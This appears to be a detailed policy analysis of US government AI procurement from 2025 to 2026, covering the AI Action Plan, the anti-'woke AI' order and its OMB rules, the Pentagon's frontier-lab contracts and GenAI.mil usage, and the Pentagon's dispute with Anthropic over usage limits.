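The AI Action Plan also addressed an obstacle to classified sales, the need for suitable computers inside secret networks. It recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others write security standards for AI data centers built to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It also recommended that agencies make more use of classified computing.

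### Models for every employee and research on reliability

The plan's clearest sign of demand for frontier AI was in its section on government as a whole, which recommended requiring agencies to ensure, "to the maximum extent practicable", that all employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models have access to them and training in their use. In NSM-25, Biden had tried to make it easier for agencies to buy frontier models but had not proposed giving them to everyone who might find them useful.

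The General Services Administration (GSA) would manage an "AI procurement toolbox". Any agency could use it to choose among several models that complied with privacy and transparency laws, adapt them to its own work and see how other agencies used AI. Because the toolbox would offer rival labs' models together, an agency could switch between labs more easily.

The AI Action Plan also recommended that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence regularly assess how far American security agencies had adopted AI compared with those of competitors and adversaries, and adjust their own efforts in response. These assessments could have kept up the pressure to buy, since a finding that China was ahead would give officials a reason to spend more. But comparing adoption does not show whether the tools improve anyone's work, and an agency can score well just by giving its staff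 accounts.

The AI Action Plan says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". It recommends a research program led by DARPA, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The program would cover interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness against inputs that an enemy designs to fool them. The plan also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

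Biden's advisers had argued that safeguards would help agencies adopt AI faster. Trump's advisers made a similar case for research, expecting breakthroughs in understanding AI to let the military use it for more dangerous tasks. But their recommendation on workflows did not depend on those breakthroughs.

### The labs' requests and the plan

The labs had sent the White House their own proposals in March. The plan adopted many of their broad aims but fewer of their specific requests.

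| What labs requested in March 2025 | What the plan recommended in July |
|---|---|
| Much wider use of AI by federal employees (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Frontier models for every employee whose work could benefit |
| Keeping the government's AI testing body (Anthropic) | A leading role for CAISI in testing frontier models for national security risks |
| Quicker security clearances and classified channels to intelligence agencies (Anthropic) | Joint work with labs on security threats, but no mention of clearances |
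| A temporary waiver from FedRAMP security approval (OpenAI) | No mention of FedRAMP |
| Custom models trained on classified data (OpenAI) | Freedom for agencies to customize models, but no mention of training on classified data |
| Easier movement of data between suppliers (Google) | A choice of several models through the GSA |
| Support for open models (Meta) | A full section in favor of them |
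| More electricity for data centers | Faster permits and a larger power grid |
| Relief from state AI laws | Limits on some federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| A right to train on copyrighted material | No mention |

Anthropic said publicly that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reprinted the statement along with praise from dozens of companies and trade groups. One of them, the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, also said it saw several of its recommendations in the plan. There were more than 10,000 submissions, so many people could find their own ideas in the final text. The overlap shows that the labs and the White House wanted similar things by July 2025, but it is weak evidence that any one lab persuaded the advisers.

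The plan's omissions matter more for defense. It contained no specific remedy for slow security approvals or the shortage of staff with security clearances. The Pentagon had announced its awards to several labs earlier that month, so the plan cannot explain them.

### Executive Order 14319 and its two principles

The plan also recommended that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump put a version of this recommendation into force the same day with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025).

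Trump justified the order by calling diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI" and giving three examples without naming the companies. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third had said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) added that such biases could erode public trust in AI.

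Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but that it had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This distinction is reasonable, since any customer may insist on a reliable product. But the order's examples fit its binding requirement loosely, because two of the three are about images and the requirement covers only large language models, which produce text.

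Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

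That exception lets a speechwriter ask for a one-sided argument, because the user has prompted it. Trump also told OMB to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. A lab that disclosed a slanted instruction could argue that it had complied, but an agency could reply that the model still had to be neutral.

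Each new contract for a language model had to require compliance with both principles. If a vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of use. If the model was already part of an agency's software, that bill could be larger than the lab's revenue from a cheap introductory offer.

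### The vendor rules in M-26-04

OMB's guidance was due on November 20, 2025, and came out three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-26-04, applied the principles to every language model an agency buys, regardless of intended use. The rules took effect immediately for new solicitations and orders. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and create a way for their staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

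Every vendor has to supply four things:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, a document that typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Labs already published most of this for ordinary customers, so meeting the minimum took them little extra work. The first item, the usage policy, is useful for more than assessing political bias, because an agency that reads it before signing will know which uses the lab forbids.

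An agency may ask for more if its planned use of the model requires it. It can request the system prompt, details of the content filters, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and a list of any training done abroad. It can also ask whether the lab altered the model to comply with a foreign government's rules, such as the European Union's AI Act. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. Resellers may have trouble answering these requests because a company that only distributes a model may know little about how the lab trained it.

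Agencies must treat the relevant terms as "material" to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend.

In the order, Trump told OMB to "make exceptions as appropriate" for language models in national security systems. In M-26-04, Vought exempted these systems entirely, although he encouraged agencies to apply the rules there "to the extent practicable". Unlike his April memorandum on purchasing, M-26-04 has no separate exemption for intelligence agencies, so the new rules cover those agencies' ordinary office chatbots.

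The Pentagon took up the idea anyway. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it promised to remove DEI considerations from AI so that its systems would be "objective, mission first systems", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War launches AI Acceleration Strategy to fast-track military adoption*. A lab could therefore expect the Pentagon to raise the subject even where M-26-04 did not apply.

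### Vague standards, private speech and the labs' response

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the aim of unbiased AI but doubted that agencies could enforce the standard. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argued that a language model reproduces patterns in its training data and cannot determine what is true. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. Her description understates what models can do when they search for and check sources. But the standard is still hard to enforce, because neither document says how many wrong or slanted answers amount to a violation.

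The order is especially unclear about race. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called its implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The order defines DEI to include both incorporating "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism and suppressing facts about race. If an employee asks why home ownership differs between racial groups, an accurate answer may have to discuss past discrimination in lending. A cautious lab might train its model to say less about the subject, which would conflict with the order's truth-seeking principle.

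Hickok also objected that vendors would test their own products and could hand over vague model cards. Vought required no minimum level of detail and no independent check of a vendor's bias tests. Hickok's complaint that reports of bad answers go only to the vendor is less convincing, because M-26-04 also tells agencies to create their own reporting process, though it does not give the public one.

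The order also faces a free-speech objection. The government can decide what to buy, but the Supreme Court ruled in a 2013 case about funding for AIDS programs that the government may not use funding conditions to control what a recipient says outside the funded work. Trump's order applies to how a company develops its model, and a lab usually trains one model for all its customers. A condition in a federal contract could therefore change the answers that everyone gets.

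The administration's best reply is that a lab can give government users separate instructions and leave its commercial product unchanged. M-26-04 lists such instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. Trump also told OMB to avoid excessive detail and leave vendors room to comply in different ways, which makes the rules easier to defend in court but also vaguer.

There is limited evidence that the labs changed anything in response. OpenAI published a test of political bias in its models in October 2025, and Anthropic did the same in November. Anthropic's test compared answers to pairs of prompts from opposing political viewpoints, and a month later Vought gave prompt pairs on political topics as an example of a testing method. The timing suggests the tests could have been a response to the order, but both labs had worked on political bias before Trump signed it. OMB may also have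 adopted methods the labs already used.

xAI's record suggests that the pressure was weak. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged political bias in its model card for Grok 4, but an updated card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". She and other campaigners had warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing answers that promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that the administration had not imposed any as of March 2026.

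Contract dates may delay enforcement further. xAI's agreement with the civilian agencies, signed in September 2025, runs for 18 months. Unless officials amend it early, the new terms might not apply to it until about March 2027, nine months before M-26-04 expires.

### Progress by late 2026

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence up to August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. "Complete" meant only that an agency had produced a public administrative result, such as a guideline or a program. The paper found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved their purchasing or built anything.

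The recommendations on access and purchasing advanced furthest. In August 2025, the GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try several companies' models. The launch came within six weeks of the plan, so the GSA had almost certainly started work on it earlier. USAi was free at first, but agencies will have to reimburse its costs from fiscal 2027, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. The Wilson Center cited a GAO finding that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

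Access to commercial AI models at the Pentagon grew quickly after it launched its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had over 1.2 million users by May. The figure passed 1.5 million in June, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, or about half of the three million people the department hoped to reach. The Air Force's Personnel Center (2026) reported on September 1 that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the platform.

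Stanley also said that since the plan came out, his office had cut the time to award an "other transaction" agreement from years to as little as 45 days. The 45-day figure is a best case, and the plan may have contributed little to the reduction, because Hegseth and Trump had both pushed for these agreements months earlier.

Progress on the five defense actions was uneven:

More than 30,000 people had received training on GenAI.mil by May 2026, about one for every 40 users. The Pentagon also promised in its January strategy to recruit technical specialists, according to its *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*.

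In the defense act of December 2025, Congress provided for something similar to the virtual proving ground. The act requires a task force on AI sandboxes by April 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes these sandboxes as isolated computing environments for experiments, training and development. Stanley's office was also working on Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment for developing tactics that combine people and machines. But in June 2026 Trump called for a plan for computing resources that would include a dedicated AI test range, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI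 and Streamline Procurement*. This suggests that the proving ground was not yet fully operating.

**Automated workflows.** Stanley reported that GenAI.mil had more than 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. His examples included searching federal law and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. He did not mention a priority list or say how many agents had permanently replaced an older way of working, and a count of agents includes ones that people built and abandoned. The department was making its Maven targeting system a permanent program, but Maven dates from 2017.

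For emergency computing, the Pentagon put more emphasis on building its own capacity. Stanley described a three-level network called the AI Arsenal, ranging from national centers of more than 100 megawatts to portable units for troops in the field. The largest centers would train models on classified data, which resembles OpenAI's request of March 2025, though Stanley did not say which companies would take part. He said the department was also working with industry to use existing capacity. He did not mention priority in an emergency, though agreements on that could exist without being public. The need for emergency computing had become more obvious by then, because Iran had attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in that year's fighting.

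In October 2026, the Naval Academy announced a new school for "super intelligence", information warfare and robotics, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). The school would teach much of what the advisers had in mind, but the academy is not one of the Senior Military Colleges named in the plan.

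## June to December 2025: the contracts, their size and the one-dollar offers

Four of the five leading labs signed agreements with the Department of Defense in the six weeks before the White House published the AI Action Plan. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) chose OpenAI in June 2025 and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, for a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the CDAO committed only about $8 million at the start.

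### Prototypes of AI agents

All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type that the Pentagon was already using heavily. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describe the work in almost identical words, as prototype AI for both "warfighting and enterprise domains". Enterprise here means office work, such as personnel, finance and health records. The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI. AIQ Phase must have signed for xAI, because the CDAO named four labs and the other three appear under their own names.

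CDAO (2025) announced that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows," in which AI agents carry out the steps of a job. OpenAI and the Pentagon described the purpose differently. OpenAI (2025) described cyber defense and administrative work, such as helping military families get health care and making sense of purchasing data. A CDAO official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* wanted agents to increase "Joint Force lethality" as well as office efficiency. An OpenAI spokesperson told the same outlet that every use had to follow the company's policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an agent that plans fuel deliveries makes a force more lethal without being a weapon. But neither side said how much other military planning the agents could do before breaching those policies.

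The Intercept later sued for the contract paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the labs had agreed not only to supply software but also to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI, brief officials on their models' performance and likely development, and join simulated exercises. In return, they could receive test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and the department's plans for future adoption. This information could be worth more to a lab than the initial payment, because a lab that knows what its customer intends to buy can prepare for it.

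The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments. It makes sense to ask the labs, since they know the most about their unreleased models. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on their forecasts without checking them, and the CDAO disclosed little about its own checks. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had vetted the four models before signing, an official replied by describing the purpose of the awards.

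### The money behind the ceilings

The Pentagon's notices give both the ceiling and the amount committed at signing, which was $1,999,998 for each lab. For OpenAI, that was about 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO used all its options on all four agreements.

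The commitment to OpenAI had grown by only one dollar by March 31, 2026, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025 and show the original amount.

| Lab | Date of notice | Ceiling | Committed at award | Latest recorded commitment | Recorded end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
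| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |

The end dates differ from the Pentagon's estimate, given in its notices, that all the work would finish in July 2026. OpenAI's original end date was June 2026, and officials later extended it by a year. Anthropic described its award from the start as a two-year agreement.

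The Pentagon expanded the work during that time. The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts added items for the labs to deliver, though officials blacked out the descriptions. In OpenAI's case, the Pentagon negotiated changes in February 2026, but the spending record from the end of March still shows only the extra dollar. Perhaps the original payment covered the added work, the money came through another contract or a classified budget, or the record was out of date. The record is good evidence of what the CDAO committed at first, but it cannot show everything the Pentagon paid for OpenAI's models.

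Other military offices were buying too. In October 2025, US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov. That was 75 percent more than the CDAO had committed to OpenAI, but the Cyber Command agreement attracted much less attention because its ceiling was so low.

These sums were tiny for the labs. Breaking Defense reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year in June 2025. At that rate, the company took in as much as the CDAO's initial $2 million in less than two hours. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added about 1 percent to its annual revenue. If OpenAI signed the agreement for money, it was probably hoping for later sales. The company's spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement," meaning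 a purchase for regular use after the trial.

### What the CDAO cited

The Action Plan cannot have caused these awards, because OpenAI's came 37 days before it and the other three nine days before. Officials could have anticipated the plan, which Trump had ordered in January. But HigherGov lists all four agreements as openly competed, so the CDAO must have begun the process some time before June 16. The day after OpenAI's award became public, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that agreements with other frontier labs would follow within weeks.

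In its July announcement, the CDAO wrote that the department was taking a "commercial-first approach" to AI and that the office had used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning its own power to sign agreements. It did not cite any presidential directive. The phrase "commercial-first approach" resembles Trump's April 9 order, which gave commercial products first preference in military purchasing, and Hegseth's March instruction on buying software. Both probably made the awards easier to approve, but they applied to military purchasing in general, and neither required the CDAO to hire AI labs.

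A more specific origin is the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO had launched in December 2024 to test frontier models. When DefenseScoop tried to work out what OpenAI would do, it consulted the cell's published list of uses, which has the same two headings, warfighting and enterprise management. The funding is also consistent with this origin, since the CDAO paid the labs from fiscal 2025 research funds, which also supported the cell. The initial $8 million would have used less than a quarter of the $35 million planned for the cell's four frontier pilots. No official has publicly confirmed that the awards came out of the cell's budget, but the cell is a better explanation than the White House plan, which did not yet exist.

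Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) suggested that the Pentagon's latest budget request, which sought billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, could be a key reason for the labs' growing interest in government work. The CDAO made its first payments from money it already had, but the request helps explain why a lab would accept such a small initial commitment, because it signaled that much larger purchases might follow.

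### Government versions of the models

The labs had already started building products for this market. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot for agencies, in January 2025. Anthropic followed in June with Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, according to Research & Development World. A government version can run where an agency keeps its sensitive data, which the public version normally can't do.

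On the day of its award, OpenAI grouped its government business under the name OpenAI for Government. It offered agencies its most capable models in secure environments, help from its staff, early information about upcoming products and, for a limited number of customers, custom models for national security. OpenAI listed existing work with national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. It also cited a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks.

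The custom models led to a dispute over what the Pentagon had ordered. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had removed it. The document suggests that officials wanted a model that behaved differently from the public one, whether or not OpenAI agreed to supply it.

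Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company's earliest federal deployments were in national security and had begun more than a year before its award, so they too predated NSM-25. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, likewise presented Google's award as extending its long collaboration with the Pentagon.

xAI had more to gain from the announcement because it was newer to government sales. It launched Grok for Government on July 14 and said that every federal department, agency or office could now buy its products, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported. The company also wanted state, local and national security customers. The award gave it the same standing at the Pentagon as three labs with earlier government business, so easier market entry is a more plausible explanation for xAI's move than for Google's.

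### Offers of a dollar or less

In August, the labs began offering their products to the rest of the government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated the terms under its OneGov program, which makes a single offer available across agencies. GSA (2025) announced on August 6 that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency. On August 12, GSA (2025) announced a $1 offer from Anthropic for Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, open to executive agencies, Congress and the courts. On August 21, GSA (2025) added Gemini for Government, a package of Google's AI and cloud services at "deeply discounted prices".

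xAI joined in September with an 18-month agreement. Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the price as 42 cents per user. The unit was more likely the agency, as in OpenAI's deal. The difference matters, because a department with 100,000 users would pay $42,000 at 42 cents each but only 42 cents if the price covered the whole department.

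For comparison, OpenAI later said its normal license fee for governments was $15 per user per month. At that rate, licenses for 10,000 employees would cost $1.8 million a year. The labs also paid for the computing behind every answer, so a popular offer could be expensive for them.

The best explanation for the low prices is that the companies wanted to enter the market. Once employees have written instructions for a model, stored files in it and built agents on it, their agency has a reason to keep it when the price goes up. OpenAI's next offer fits this explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, published on September 10, 2026, announced a multi-year agreement with the GSA that dropped the license fee to zero and took 50 percent off usage charges. Under those terms, OpenAI earns more as employees use its models more. OpenAI also extended the offer to state, local and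 tribal governments, which Trump's directives to federal agencies do not cover.

Competition probably pushed prices down further. Once OpenAI had offered its product for a dollar, Anthropic and Google would have struggled to charge agencies full price for a similar one. A lab could feel this pressure whether or not it cared about the president's policies. The free license in 2026 suggests that none of the labs was yet in a strong enough position to charge for basic access.

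The labs may also have wanted political goodwill. The GSA presented Anthropic's offer as a way to "cement U.S. leadership" in AI, so a cheap deal gave officials an early success to announce. Anthropic also included Congress and the courts in its offer, which fits this motive because they write and interpret the laws that labs must follow. But both also have thousands of staff who read and draft documents, which makes them likely customers for a chatbot.

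The Action Plan is a more plausible influence on these deals than on the CDAO awards, because it came out before the deals but after the awards. It recommended frontier models for every federal employee who could benefit and gave the GSA the job of offering agencies a choice of them. OpenAI's deal followed two weeks later, which is very little time to negotiate an offer to the entire government, and there are signs that the work had started earlier. On July 14, the CDAO wrote that it was already working with the GSA to use the government's combined buying power for AI, and xAI announced the same day that all agencies could buy its products. The plan may have sped up the deals, and it gave labs reason to expect many users, but it does not explain the one-dollar price because it did not call for discounts.

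### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform on December 9, 2025, for service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only model at first, but officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added soon. Of the Pentagon's projects in this period, GenAI.mil comes closest to the plan's recommendation of access for every employee.

The other models took much longer than "soon" implied. The Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but ChatGPT and Grok did not appear on the platform until August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributed months of the wait for ChatGPT to security testing. Both models had to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude was never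 added, because the department and Anthropic fell out over contract terms early in 2026.

Google was therefore the only lab on the platform for almost nine months. The four labs had won equal awards in July 2025, but only Gemini was available to most of the workforce when people first learned to use such tools. This could give Google a lasting advantage if employees have built their routines around Gemini.

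Usage grew quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the launch. In remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June, he said that people had not known where to find the tools or what to use them for, and that the rules were unclear, "so we just blew through that". Michael credited the growth to giving people a tool. Biden's officials had also blamed unclear rules for slow adoption, but they responded by listing prohibited and high-impact uses.

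He may have given the wrong date for the starting figure. His deputy, James Mazol, told a conference in September that there were 80,000 users when Trump's appointees arrived, which would be early 2025. Some of the growth could therefore have happened before GenAI.mil existed, but most of it came later. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform had over one million unique users within two months. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had by then made it their preferred AI system. Posters in the Pentagon told employees that they were "highly encouraged" to use it.

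A count of unique users includes anyone who tried the platform once. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that, as of May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts. That is roughly 44 prompts each in a little over five months, or about two a week. The typical rate was somewhat higher because some users joined late, but many people still used the platform only occasionally.

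In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". This was almost certainly an exaggeration. Even one prompt per person per day would have produced 57 million prompts in 38 days. Mazol gave a more believable account in September. He said 1.7 million people had used the platform and about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That is about one in six of the department's three million personnel.

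*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the latest figure on September 24, two days after Mazol spoke. That weekly figure is hard to reconcile with Mazol's because it exceeds his total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol may have repeated an old total, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could also have brought in new users, or the weekly figure may double-count people who used two models.

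Figures for AI agents vary even more. One official said in April that staff had created 100,000, while Stanley told Congress in May that there were more than 60,000. The CDAO later wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in the first six months. Some of these figures may count all agents created, and others only those still in use. The office also claimed that the platform had cut many tasks from months to days, but did not name the tasks or say how it measured the time.

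Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. At the same conference, Stanley worried about the computing power this would need. "AI is getting put into everything," he said. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the task to reduce running costs. That could mean using a smaller, cheaper model than a frontier system for a travel form or a routine summary.

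## January to May 2026: contract terms for all lawful uses and the dispute with Anthropic

A month after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to stop accepting labs' limits on lawful military uses of their models. Anthropic, whose models the military had used since 2024, refused to drop two such limits. In response, Trump and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from the entire government and from every business that works with the military. One federal court struck down those measures in August 2026. A second court upheld a narrower ban the next month, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's Claude out of its systems.

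### Hegseth's January strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out the new policy in a six-page AI strategy that Hegseth issued on January 9. He cited Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan as the basis for making the military an "AI-first" force. The CDAO had cited no presidential directive when it announced the labs' awards in July 2025, so the strategy is a clearer example than the awards of White House policy affecting the Pentagon's contracts. But neither the order nor the plan had asked the department to reject labs' usage policies, and that instruction seems to have been Hegseth's own.

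He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services.

An "any lawful use" clause shifts control over the limits on a model's use from the lab to the government. Suppose an agency legally buys phone location records from a data broker and wants to use a model to track thousands of Americans' daily movements. A lab could forbid this in its usage policy, and the agency would have to comply if its contract included that policy. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency's lawyers would only have to conclude that the law allows it. For autonomous weapons, much of the restriction would come from Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite without congressional approval.

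Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange for vendors' latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A lab that could not deliver updates that quickly might lose to a rival with a slightly weaker model. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as people intend. The Pentagon was far from meeting the 30-day target in its first year, as the wait for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil showed.

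Where Biden's officials had defended safeguards as an aid to adoption, Hegseth named testing, security approvals and contracting as areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Most of his deadlines fell within six months:

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | February 8, 2026 | Each service and command picks at least three AI projects to speed up and names a lead for AI |
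| 60 days | March 10, 2026 | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
| 90 days | April 9, 2026 | The CDAO sets benchmarks for models' objectivity |
| 180 days | July 8, 2026 | "Any lawful use" language goes into AI contracts |
| Six months | July 9, 2026 | Seven lead projects give their first demonstrations |

The lead projects include GenAI.mil and a network of AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The agent network is close to one of the uses Anthropic was refusing to allow.

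### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic for these terms before Hegseth wrote them into his strategy. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. In the fall of 2025, while the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

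Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. It had already loosened them since 2024, and by January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the company would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that lawmakers did not foresee, so a practice could be legal and still go much further than Congress intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The Pentagon could test the argument about weapons, which would weaken as models improved, but better models would make the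 surveillance problem worse unless Congress changed the law.

The Pentagon held that elected officials and the law should determine how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael also objected to how the limits would work in practice. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. This objection is serious if a commander might have to wait for a company's answer during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

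The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 worsened the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later appeals court opinion at length, says that Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the final break that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

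### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

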